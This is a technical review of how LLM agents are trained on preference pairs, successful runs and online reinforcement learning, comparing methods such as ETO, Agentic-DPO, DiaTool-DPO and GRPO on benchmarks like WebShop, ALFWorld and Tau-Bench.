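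Xiong and colleagues even treat exploration as a flaw in ETO. In their ALFWorld example, both agents have to cool a potato and put it in the microwave. The ETO agent opened the fridge, closed it again and then found the potato in the sink. Xiong and colleagues call this "blind exploration". The IPR agent went straight to the sink, but the example doesn't show how it knew to look there, so it may have guessed. The mistake that made the ETO agent fail came later, when it tried to cool the potato without picking it up.

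Lan and colleagues measured search directly in WebShop by recording the share of test tasks in which each agent clicked "Next" to see more results or "Back to search" to abandon a product and start again. They also recorded the share in which the agent used these buttons and succeeded.

| Agent | Used "Next" | Won using "Next" | Used "Back" | Won using "Back" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.8% | 2.8% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
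| SFT on all expert runs | 16.8% | 2.8% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| SFT on successful expert runs | 13.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| ETO | 9.6% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| RFT | 9.6% | 4.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% |
| EEF | 13.2% | 6.8% | 12.0% | 5.2% |

After preference training, the ETO agent searched less than the agent trained to imitate successful runs, using both buttons less often. It also succeeded less often when it did search, winning an eighth of the tasks in which it clicked "Next", compared with a third for the imitation-trained agent.

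Labeling whole runs may be one reason. The clone won 33% of the tasks in which it clicked "Next" and 48% of the others, presumably because agents need more results mainly on hard tasks. If the same holds in training, clicks on "Next" will be more common in failed runs, and DPO will make them less likely even when they were the right move. The expert runs in the pairs could offset this if they contain enough clicks on "Next". Lan and colleagues make a related criticism, that ETO treats every action in a failed run as bad.

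In the first two rows for cloned agents, removing GPT-4's failures from the training data cut the clone's use of "Back" from 9.6% to 4.0% of tasks, while its overall win rate rose from 37.2% to 46.4%. So more searching doesn't always mean more success. EEF's agent combined more searching with more success. Asked for a memory-foam loveseat, it found no match on the first page, went to the second, and found one there, whereas the RFT agent bought the first sofa listed.

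Button counts are still a narrow measure of exploration. They leave out reworded searches and products that the agent opens and rejects, and an agent that writes a better query needs a second page less often. Another common measure, whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, is less direct. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) points out that this measure can change with the sampling temperature or the variety of solutions, even if the agent reaches no more useful states.

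Ye and colleagues designed a task-free test that avoids these problems. They gave agents up to 100 steps to explore ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game with hidden recipes, and measured the share of checkpoints on a prepared list that the agents discovered. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% on average. After reinforcement learning on tasks alone, its average task success rate rose from 23.4% to 73.9%, but it discovered only 18.8% of the checkpoints.

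When they alternated this training with exploration practice, rewarded by the share of checkpoints the agent discovered, success rose to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when the agent could explore before receiving its task. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the share of information-seeking actions rose from 1.0% to 7.5%. They did not test an agent trained on preference pairs. Running an ETO agent and its clone through the same 100-step test would show whether preference training has the same side effect.

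## What happened when agents were trained on pairs of single tool calls?

A pair of tool calls made in the same state isolates one decision, but someone still has to show that the rejected call was worse. This can be difficult when several calls would have moved the task forward.

### ToolBench's search trees

Chen and colleagues found ready-made comparisons in ToolBench, the collection of real web interfaces described in the first section. ChatGPT produced its demonstrations by depth-first search, so each one is a tree whose nodes are tool calls. Whenever ChatGPT abandons a branch and returns to an earlier node, it receives a prompt that lists the calls already tried there and instructs it to make a different one. An earlier model, ToolLLaMA, was trained only on the path in each tree that ended in an answer.

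Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with this tree, in which node 0 is the starting point:

| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 2 | Failed |
| 0 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 | Failed |
| 0 → 3 → 7 → 8 | Failed |
| 0 → 9 → 10 → 11 | Failed |
| 0 → 9 → 12 → 13 → 14 → 15 | Answer |

*Path-wise* pairs set the successful path against each failed path, which gives four pairs. *Step-wise* pairs compare only the calls at forks along the successful path, which gives three: at node 0, call 9 is preferred to calls 1 and 3, and at node 9, call 12 is preferred to call 10. Chen and colleagues chose step-wise pairs because an agent also picks one call at a time, and because they expected path-wise pairs to generalise poorly to new tools. They did not test the two methods against each other. Step-wise pairs leave out the fork at node 3, so the student learns to avoid that branch but not what to do if it ends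 up there.

ToolBench yielded 69,393 step-wise pairs. In one, a user wants the details, reviews and offers for a product, and the agent has already fetched the details and reviews. The preferred call fetches the offers, while the rejected call fetches the details again.

When ChatGPT made the preferred calls, it had information that the student lacks. By the time it tried call 9, its prompt described calls 1 and 3. Chen and colleagues removed these prompts from the training data, so the student has to prefer call 9 without that information. The student can learn something useful if branch 3 was generally a bad choice, but not if the tool was only down that day.

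### Do the pairs improve tool use?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the successful paths, then trained it with DPO on 8,202 pairs to produce TP-LLaMA. At test time, both the fine-tuned model and TP-LLaMA could search trees as ChatGPT had. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent gave a final answer within 200 actions. The win rate is how often ChatGPT chose the agent's solution over its own.

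| Test tasks | Pass rate, clone | Pass rate, TP-LLaMA | Win rate, clone | Win rate, TP-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, seen in training | 47% | 55% | 54% | 56% |
| One new tool, familiar category | 53% | 65% | 51% | 59% |
| One new tool, new category | 72% | 80% | 56% | 54% |
| Several tools from one category | 48% | 62% | 65% | 70% |
| Several tools from a new category | 63% | 67% | 57% | 64% |
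| Several tools from different categories | 35% | 61% | 81% | 86% |
| Average | 53% | 65% | 61% | 65% |

The pass rate also rose by 8 to 18 points with three other base models, and the gains extended to tools that neither model had seen in training. TP-LLaMA needed 22.62 steps on average to finish a task, compared with 32.06 for the clone, because preference training led it to try fewer branches at run time.

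However, the pass rate counts any run in which the agent calls the function for giving a final answer and the text doesn't contain words such as "sorry", whether or not the answer is right. A successful path never includes giving up, so giving up can only be the rejected choice in the training pairs. An agent that learns never to give up will pass more often even if its answers are no better.

In one test, a user asked for award-winning films on Vimeo, people to invite as festival judges, and a streaming link for a YouTube video. The Vimeo tools weren't working. The clone kept trying them and gave up after exploring eight paths. TP-LLaMA switched to the YouTube tool and returned the link, which is more helpful than giving up but meets only one of the three requests.

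Chen and colleagues also measured a stricter pass rate, for which a GPT-3.5 model judges whether the answer resolves the request. It rose from 29% to 36% with one version of the judge and from 50% to 53% with another. The second gain could be due to chance, because the test has at most 1,100 tasks and the standard error of the difference is about two points.

The large gain on tasks with tools from different categories may also be somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues chose the amount of training data after small-scale tests, in which a model trained on a larger set scored only 36% on these tasks. They also didn't compare TP-LLaMA with a clone that received extra SFT on the preferred calls, so some of the improvement could come from training on more good examples.

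All the failures in these pairs are ChatGPT's, so the student may also spend much of its training learning to avoid mistakes it wouldn't have made.

### Using the student's own likely mistakes

Chen and Yuille's method, Agentic-DPO, takes the rejected call from the student instead. It trains the student to prefer the expert's call to its own most likely alternative, without executing either. The student starts as a clone that has seen each call written in several formats. In each round, the method draws four samples from the student at each state and skips the state if none is a valid call that differs from the expert's. The sampling and training repeat with the updated student, for five rounds in total.

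The formats combine two layouts with two sets of tool names. For example, find_user_id_by_name_zip sometimes appears as lookup_customer_by_name_zip, in both the tool list and the call. During preference training, both calls in a pair use the same format. Otherwise, DPO might train the model to favour the expert's call for the way it is written rather than for the choice of tool.

Chen and Yuille tested the method on StableToolBench, on Tau-Bench's retail tasks, where agents serve simulated customers, and on Mind2Web, which uses recorded web pages. They compared it with ETO, the whole-run method from the previous section, and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), a version of SFT that gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows percentages for Qwen3.5 models with 2 or 9 billion parameters, and the standard deviation over three training runs.

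| Method | StableToolBench, 2B | Tau-Bench retail, 2B | Tau-Bench retail, 9B | Mind2Web, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 18.0 ± 2.0 | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 45.6 ± 2.4 |
| SFT with varied formats | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 22.1 ± 3.1 | 23.8 ± 4.2 | 52.4 ± 2.1 |
| DFT | 85.2 ± 6.5 | 25.4 ± 2.8 | 33.0 ± 3.0 | 55.6 ± 1.8 |
| ETO | 85.3 ± 2.2 | 28.5 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 11.8 | 56.8 ± 2.5 |
| GRPO | 85.0 ± 2.9 | 32.1 ± 1.9 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | not tested |
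| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 ± 1.3 | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 64.4 ± 1.2 |

With the larger model on Tau-Bench, Agentic-DPO did about as well as GRPO. An Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, which has to run whole conversations.

ETO beat SFT on Tau-Bench with the smaller model but was very unstable with the larger one. Given the larger model's average and standard deviation, at least one of its three ETO runs must have scored about 14% or less, below the 16.5% the model scored before any training.

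### How much of the gain comes from preferences?

On StableToolBench, the smaller model improved by 33.8 points over plain SFT, and varied formats alone account for 26.3 of those points. When Chen and Yuille left out the varied formats and kept the preference stage, the model still reached 88.0%. Either change provides most of the improvement without the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

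Varied formats helped much less on Tau-Bench, where they improved the larger model by 2.1 points and the preference stage added another 17.6. DFT, which uses no rejected calls, also improved on plain SFT by 11.3 points. Better use of the expert's calls can therefore produce more than half of Agentic-DPO's total gain.

The preference stage also contains a good deal of imitation, because its SFT term initially pushes the student in the same direction as DPO. To see why, let $z$ be the scores that the student turns into probabilities for each possible call, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the student's starting probabilities, and $q$ the expert's choice, with probability 1 on one call. If the rejected calls are random samples from the student, the average gradients at the start are

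$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - q, \qquad \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - q)$$

Suppose the student gives the expert's call a probability of 0.6 and two wrong calls 0.3 and 0.1. SFT changes their scores in the proportions +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Each DPO pair raises the score of the expert's call and lowers that of the rejected call by the same amount. The rejected call is the first wrong one in 30% of samples and the second in 10%. In the other 60%, the student picks the expert's call, so nothing changes. The average DPO change is therefore also +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, multiplied by $\beta/2$.

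Agentic-DPO rejects the most likely wrong call it finds instead of a random one. If it always finds the first wrong call in the example, the proportions become +1, −1 and 0. The direction is no longer identical, but it still makes the expert's call more likely.

DPO's effect is even weaker than the published $\beta$ of 0.008 suggests, because the method divides $\beta$ by the square root of the token length of the longer call in the pair. For a 100-token call, $\beta$ is effectively 0.0008. In the simplified analysis, the SFT term raises the probability of the expert's call more strongly than DPO does until that probability reaches about 99.9%. At that point, four samples would rarely include any other call.

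The gain may come more from the choice of states than from the DPO term. The method skips states where the student's samples all agree with the expert, so the SFT term gives the student extra training on states where it still differs. Running the same stage without the DPO term would show whether this extra training explains the gain, but Chen and Yuille's ablations don't include that test.

Removing the SFT term from the preference stage, while keeping DPO, lowered the smaller model's score on StableToolBench to 72.5%, from 83.4% before that stage. Skipping the initial SFT lowered the score to 0%, compared with 45.2% for the untrained model, because none of the model's output was a valid call.

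Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method cannot discover new states that the student's own behaviour leads to. They recommend online training for tasks that require exploring far beyond the expert's runs.

### Holding the good examples constant

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, used a kind of control that the Agentic-DPO experiments lacked. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on correct runs. They then trained it for another 300 steps in several ways. Every version was trained on the same amount of correct behaviour, and all but the control also learned from rejected actions.

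The rejected actions included sending an email without asking the user, inventing an identifier, and looking up information the agent already had. A program confirmed that a lookup was unnecessary by replaying the run without it and checking that the result was the same.

Besides DPO, they tested unlikelihood training and negative preference optimization (NPO), which both make the rejected action less likely without comparing it directly with the better one. The harder office tasks included unfamiliar kinds of requests and irrelevant tools. The shopping tasks used only tools the model had never seen.

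| Further training | Harder office tasks | Shopping tasks | Payments, cancellations and refunds without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

Learning from rejected actions made the agents more careful, but they completed fewer tasks. A task counts as failed if the agent skips a required confirmation, so DPO's caution should have raised its score. Since it scored lower, it must have failed more tasks for other reasons. The DPO result comes from one training run, but unlikelihood training did worse than SFT in a second run too.

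The extra training also failed to fix some of the mistakes it targeted. When two contacts had the same first name, none of the agents learned to ask which one the user meant. Correct examples sometimes worked better. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced a tenth of the office tasks in the original SFT data with ones where the agent should decline because the necessary tool was missing. Success on requests to reply to someone who had never written rose from 19% to 58%. But with the new examples, unapproved payments, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 24 to 42.

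These results don't rule out a benefit from Agentic-DPO's pairs, because the rejected actions in these experiments came from rules and wasteful plans rather than from the student. In an earlier round, SFT had already made the rejected text about a thousand times less likely per token than in the original model, so the student had little left to learn from those mistakes.

In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that training on preferences did help. They trained Llama-3-8B to decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or decline because no tool fits. Each pair consists of two dialogues that begin with the same request. For example, if a user asks for the weather without naming a city, the model asks which city in the preferred dialogue and calls the tool with a made-up city in the rejected one.

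| Training | Correct calls | Asks when information is missing | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.3% | 63.9% | 82.6% |
| More SFT, on the preferred dialogues | 45.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| Plain DPO | 85.7% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| DiaTool-DPO | 85.7% | 91.7% | 91.3% |

Extra SFT taught the model to ask and decline more often, but the model then made far fewer correct calls. Plain DPO improved both skills without that loss. The full method also corrects for differences in the number of turns and requires a larger margin between the two dialogues. Like Agentic-DPO, it needed SFT first, and without SFT only 2.9% of the calls were correct.

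The evidence is limited because Jung and colleagues trained each model only once and the test appears to be small. Every published score for asking is a multiple of 1/36 and every score for declining is a multiple of 1/23, so the test probably has only 36 questions of the first type and 23 of the second. The drop in correct calls is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. It is surprising, though, because the agent calls a tool straight away in 47% of the preferred dialogues. The test also gives the agent a correct history before each turn and scores that turn separately, so it doesn't measure whether the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

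The design of the pairs may explain why the two studies disagree. In DiaTool-DPO, calling, asking and declining are each right in some pairs and wrong in others. The model can't do well just by calling tools more or less often, so it has to base its choice on the request. In Kovalenko and Redchych's data, the pairs built from standard refusals always mark the refusal as worse.

Their agents therefore became too willing to call tools. On requests that no available tool could handle, the control correctly declined 77.5% of the time and the DPO agent 69.2%. An agent that received unlikelihood training only on refusals declined 36.2% of the time. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the training also needed pairs in which declining was the better choice.

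*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) found another problem with using artificial mistakes in DPO. It paired correct calls with versions into which a model had inserted specific errors. The DPO gradient came close to zero, and both the correct and the wrong calls became less likely, a problem described in the section on how preference training works.

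### When the rejected call was also valid

In the ToolBench example, the user wanted both search results and offers, so searching would have been as good a next step as fetching the offers. If ChatGPT had searched first and that branch had later failed for an unrelated reason, the search would have become the rejected call, and DPO would have trained the student to avoid it.

Agentic-DPO rejects the student's most likely alternative to the expert's call, which makes such errors more common. Suppose a student picks the expert's call with probability 0.6, an equally good call with probability 0.25 and a bad call with probability 0.15. The method rejects the good alternative whenever it appears among the four samples, which happens 68% of the time. It rejects the bad call only when that call appears and the good alternative doesn't, which happens 19% of the time. Almost four fifths of the pairs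 would then penalise a valid call. This problem could get worse as a student improves, because more of its remaining disagreements with the expert may be harmless.

Some tests would not reveal the harm from training an agent to avoid valid alternative calls. An appendix to the Agentic-DPO paper describes its evaluation as single-turn exact match. If that applies to StableToolBench, the benchmark also counts valid alternatives as errors, so training the student to avoid them can only raise its score. Tau-Bench measures whether the agent completes the task, and Agentic-DPO also did well there, so the harm from wrongly rejected calls evidently didn't outweigh the method's benefits in that environment.

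*PivotRL* (2026) provides more direct evidence that requiring an exact match is too strict. It uses reinforcement learning at states from expert runs, without rejected calls, but faces a similar problem. A student rewarded only for reproducing the expert's action exactly scored 57.3% on Tau²-Bench, the successor to Tau-Bench, compared with 58.4% for SFT on the same data. The full method, which also rewards actions that a checker considers equivalent to the expert's, scored 63.8%. However, it also skips states that provide little signal, so the more lenient reward may not account for the whole difference.

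Another remedy is to estimate how well each action turns out. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues used tree search to try different actions and averaged the rewards of the runs that followed each one. In each pair, the preferred action comes from the best run, and the rejected one is the alternative with the lowest average. They used DPO on these pairs to train a separate model. At each step, this model scores five possible actions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

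Zhai and colleagues' scoring model, trained on pairs of single steps, raised a small agent's average reward in WebShop from 0.30 to 0.61. A scoring model trained on pairs of whole runs reached 0.50, which supports Chen and colleagues' preference for comparing single steps. Zhai and colleagues found that the scores of actions from failed and successful runs overlapped, and they note that failed runs can contain good actions. Their method still produces some wrong labels because it bases them on averages from a limited number of attempts. It also requires an environment that can return to earlier states during training.

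Even correct labels can discourage an agent from making calls that are valid in other situations. Kovalenko and Redchych's office data penalised handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. After unlikelihood training, success on shopping tasks that required adding several items to the cart fell from 96% to 30%.

The same thing can happen within a single call. In the first round of these experiments, the rejected text included the tag that closes every tool call, including correct ones. The agents trained with NPO and DPO then left between 29% and 68% of their calls unclosed. This problem didn't show up in the training curves, only when the agents attempted new tasks.

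## Do the gains come from preferences, from the agent's own experience or from reward?

Moving from cloning to a method like ETO changes three things at once. The agent trains on its own attempts, a reward determines which attempts were better, and the loss makes the worse ones less likely. Other methods make only one or two of these changes, which helps show what each contributes.

| Method | Does the agent try other actions? | What marks an action as good? | Does training make bad actions less likely? |
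|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | No | The expert chose it | Only indirectly |
| Early Experience | Yes, one step at a time | The expert chose it | Only indirectly |
| RFT | Yes | Reward | Only indirectly |
| Agentic-DPO | Yes, without executing them | The expert chose it | Yes |
| ETO | Yes | Reward | Yes |
| Online reinforcement learning | Yes, after every update | Reward | Yes |

### Learning from consequences without reward

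Early Experience, the method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose, gives an agent practice without scoring it. At each state $s_i$ in the expert's recordings, a program tries several actions that the expert did not take. It saves each action $a_i^j$ with the state $s_i^j$ that follows. The method then uses these results in one of two ways.

In *implicit world modelling*, the agent first learns to predict the results by minimising

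$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the same language model that chooses the actions. It then learns the expert's actions through ordinary cloning. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put two books on a bed and is standing at a desk with three books on it. The expert takes a book. The agent also learns that examining a drawer at this point gets the reply "Nothing happens." A clone that predicts the observations in the expert's recordings would never see that reply, because the expert didn't examine the drawer.

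In *self-reflection*, the model sees the expert's action, a few alternatives and what each led to, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. SFT then trains it to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. In WebShop, the model might explain that a 30-dollar red shirt exceeds a 20-dollar budget and a 15-dollar blue one doesn't. Because the model is instructed to justify the expert's choice, the data contain a preference in words, but the loss has no separate term penalizing the alternatives.

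The agent doesn't always generate the alternative actions itself. For world modelling in ALFWorld, Zhang, Chen and colleagues drew eight actions at random from the permitted ones at each step, which turned 21,031 expert steps into 189,279 examples. Each alternative starts from a state the expert reached and ends after one step, so the examples include the first consequence of a mistake but no demonstration of how to recover.

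The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, except in SearchQA, where the score measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Environment | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (multi-day itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (function calls over several turns) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
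| Tau-Bench | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions that need several searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (tasks on realistic websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Some of these gains are small. On ALFWorld, world modelling probably solved seven more tasks out of 128, since the scores are multiples of 1/128. But both methods beat cloning in every environment with all three models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested. World modelling used the same total number of training updates as cloning, so longer training doesn't explain its advantage.

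Both methods also helped on tasks unlike the training tasks. In ALFWorld, the Llama-3.1-8B clone fell to 63.3% on these unfamiliar tasks, while the agent trained with world modelling fell only to 78.1%. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In BFCLv3, where the new tasks lacked functions or arguments or contained much more text, the clone scored 6.7% and the better of the two methods scored 8.0%.

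In the first of two further tests, the same model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. Training on these explanations lowered success from 47.3% to 25.0% in WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% in ALFWorld. The gains therefore did not come from explanations alone.

The second test used DPO with the expert's actions as preferred and the alternatives as rejected. It reached 53.1% in WebShop and 82.8% in ALFWorld, about half the gain from world modelling. Training collapsed within tens of steps, and these scores come from the best versions before the collapse. DPO was at some disadvantage, since many of the rejected actions, such as checking the inventory, do no harm, and the researchers don't mention adding the SFT term that IPR and Agentic-DPO needed. Still, the agents in this test gained more from learning what the alternatives led to than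 from learning to avoid them.

### What rejected attempts add

Experiments on mathematics from 2024 separate successes from failures more cleanly than most agent studies do. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then compared several ways of using the models' own solutions:

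- Training on the model's own correct solutions (RFT) helped as much as doubling the original data.
- Standard DPO, which paired correct solutions with arbitrary wrong ones, brought little further improvement as the number of problems grew.
- A version of DPO that rejected wrong solutions at the step where they went off course helped as much as having eight times the data.

The third method looks for the first step after which the model usually gets the answer wrong. It treats only the solution up to that step as rejected, so training doesn't penalize the later steps.

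Eight times the data reduces errors only modestly. In these experiments, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on the harder MATH problems, where $D$ is the amount of data. At those rates, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, while doubling the data removes about 10% and 3%.

Setlur and colleagues think a model's own solutions help because they are easier for it to learn than a stronger model's. But they found that a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step, and RFT trains the model on that step too. Training on more such solutions could make performance level off or even fall. Well-chosen failures counteract this by showing which steps lower the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on these pairs is equivalent to a form of reinforcement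 learning that weights each step by how much it improves the expected result.

A failure has to be selected in some way to be informative. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, analyse a method that always prefers the expert's response to a fresh one from the model, however good the model's response is. With a linear loss, the average update is exactly the same as in SFT. The rejected responses contribute nothing, because

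$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose a model picks tool A with probability 0.6 and tool B with probability 0.4. Rejecting A lowers its score by 0.4 and raises B's by 0.4. Rejecting B lowers its score by 0.6 and raises A's by 0.6. If training rejects every sample, these changes cancel out on average, because the model picks A more often than B. If only B fails and training rejects only failures, A's score rises by 0.24 per sample on average.

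ETO isn't equivalent to SFT, however, because its loss isn't linear, it reuses the same attempts for a whole round, and it discards pairs with equal rewards. But the result suggests that having the model generate the rejected attempts isn't enough to give a method an advantage over SFT, and that the advantage depends on how the method selects or weights them.

Agents don't always benefit from more information about failures. Lan and colleagues also tested a method that trains on all of GPT-4's runs and marks the failed ones in the prompt. The resulting agent solved 37.2% of tasks on the larger WebShop data set, compared with 46.4% for an agent that cloned only the successful runs. In ScienceWorld, the scores were 54.0% and 61.0%. Cloning every run without marking the failures gave almost the same results as marking them, 37.2% on WebShop and 53.0% in ScienceWorld. Those failures were the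 expert's, but in the same study, RFT on the agent's own successes also beat ETO, which trained on the agent's failures.

### Why does training on fresh attempts help?

Online methods, which update the model and then collect new attempts from it, have done better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs in many comparisons, including one by Tajwar and colleagues in 2024. The reason isn't obvious, because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, a reward model trained on preference pairs can't contain more information than the pairs, and sampling new text from a model doesn't add any.

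In theory, the two approaches can be equivalent. Any policy defines a reward for a response, namely its total log-probability:

$$r_\pi(\tau) = \sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that correspond to policies. The reward that best fits the preference pairs then corresponds to some policy, and reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied choices recovers that policy. Fitting a policy directly to the pairs gives the same result. With a reference policy, the online method and DPO also produce the same policy if the model can represent the best one. Both results assume perfect optimisation.

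Swamy and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning and DPO differ in practice because some tasks are easier to check than to do. In WebShop, for example, a fairly simple rule can check whether a product has the right colour and costs less than 40 dollars, but finding one takes several good decisions. Preference pairs might be enough to learn the rule but not the whole shopping strategy. Reinforcement learning can then use the rule to narrow its search to policies that score well, whereas DPO has to learn the strategy directly from the pairs. Swamy and colleagues base this explanation on experiments with text summaries and don't claim to have ruled out every alternative.

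Agents have two more reasons to benefit from fresh attempts. First, their attempts provide new information, because the environment returns prices, search results and error messages that the model didn't write. Second, agents can learn to recover from mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover explains gains in ordinary text generation, where a model can't take back what it has written, but an agent that has opened the wrong product can usually return to the search results.

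### What does online reinforcement learning achieve?

GRPO, the most common starting point for recent work, compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with those of other attempts at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_N)}$$

GRPO makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. It therefore learns from failures without explicit preference pairs. Like DPO on whole trajectories, it gives every action in an attempt the same credit or blame.

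*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which also compares actions taken in the same state. This requires no extra attempts, because more than 65% of the states in its ALFWorld training occurred more than once. GiGPO scores each action by the reward that eventually followed, reduced for every step between the action and the reward.

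In the GiGPO paper's WebShop example, one run opens the wrong product, returns to the results, opens the right one and succeeds. Another run clicks "Next Page" and fails. GiGPO ranks opening the right product first, opening the wrong one second and clicking "Next Page" last. But one failed run doesn't prove that clicking "Next Page" was a mistake. With few attempts, GiGPO can discourage useful searching, just as preference training on whole runs can.

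The table shows success rates without any cloning of expert runs. Each trained result is an average over three training runs. GraphGPO is a newer method that assigns credit using a graph of the transitions in the collected attempts. Its results come from experiments in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
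|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 | 4.1% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| GraphGPO | 92.6% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 80.7% |

Another group obtained similar results in new runs with the smaller model. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026) reports 75.8% for GRPO and 85.5% for GiGPO in ALFWorld.

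In the 2024 ETO study, PPO lowered the clone's score on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 60.0 to 22.1. A year later, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 14.8% to 80.4%. The newer study used a better base model and a different set-up, so it doesn't prove that PPO would have beaten ETO with Llama-2, but it does show that the earlier collapse wasn't inherent to PPO. Lan and colleagues had cited that collapse as their reason for leaving PPO out of their comparison.

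A later rerun of ETO with Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.9% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, about the same as GRPO in the table, but only 33.2% of WebShop tasks. The test conditions differ, so the WebShop gap between the two methods is only approximate. Unlike ETO, which needs an expert run for every training task, GRPO used none.

Online reinforcement learning also helps on more realistic websites. In *WebAgent-R1* (2025), agents first learned to imitate 9,460 recorded runs, then practised on 647 tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They were tested on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks.

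| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Cloning | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| Cloning only successful runs | not tested | 23.0% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 44.8% |

For Llama, selecting successful runs added 2.4 points to plain cloning, while online reinforcement learning added 24.2. Using reward only to filter runs therefore helped much less than combining it with new attempts and learning from failures. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new attempts from that of learning from failures.

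In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the gains were largest in simulations with clear rules. Qwen2.5-7B, trained without any behavior cloning, raised its success rate from 1.5% to 50.5% in ScienceWorld and from 42% to 89% in TextCraft, but only from 9.8% to 22% in WebArena.

In one example from the study, the trained agent recovered from its own mistake. Asked to find a forum and subscribe to a popular post, it followed a wrong link and got a "Page not found" error. It then went back, searched for the forum and completed the task. The untrained agent clicked the same text from turn 4 to turn 15, although nothing changed. The training didn't always lead to good exploration. In a ScienceWorld task that required comparing several animals, the trained agent went outside, looked only at a chameleon egg and stopped.

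### Why does cloning usually come first?

In GRPO, the rewards provide no training signal when every attempt at a task gets the same score, because each score then equals the group's average. With a reward of 0 or 1 and eight attempts, the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with both a success and a failure |
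|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A weak agent learns little from most of its practice, as does one that has nearly mastered its training tasks, because its attempts at a task usually all get the same score. Partial credit helps because two failed attempts can then get different scores.

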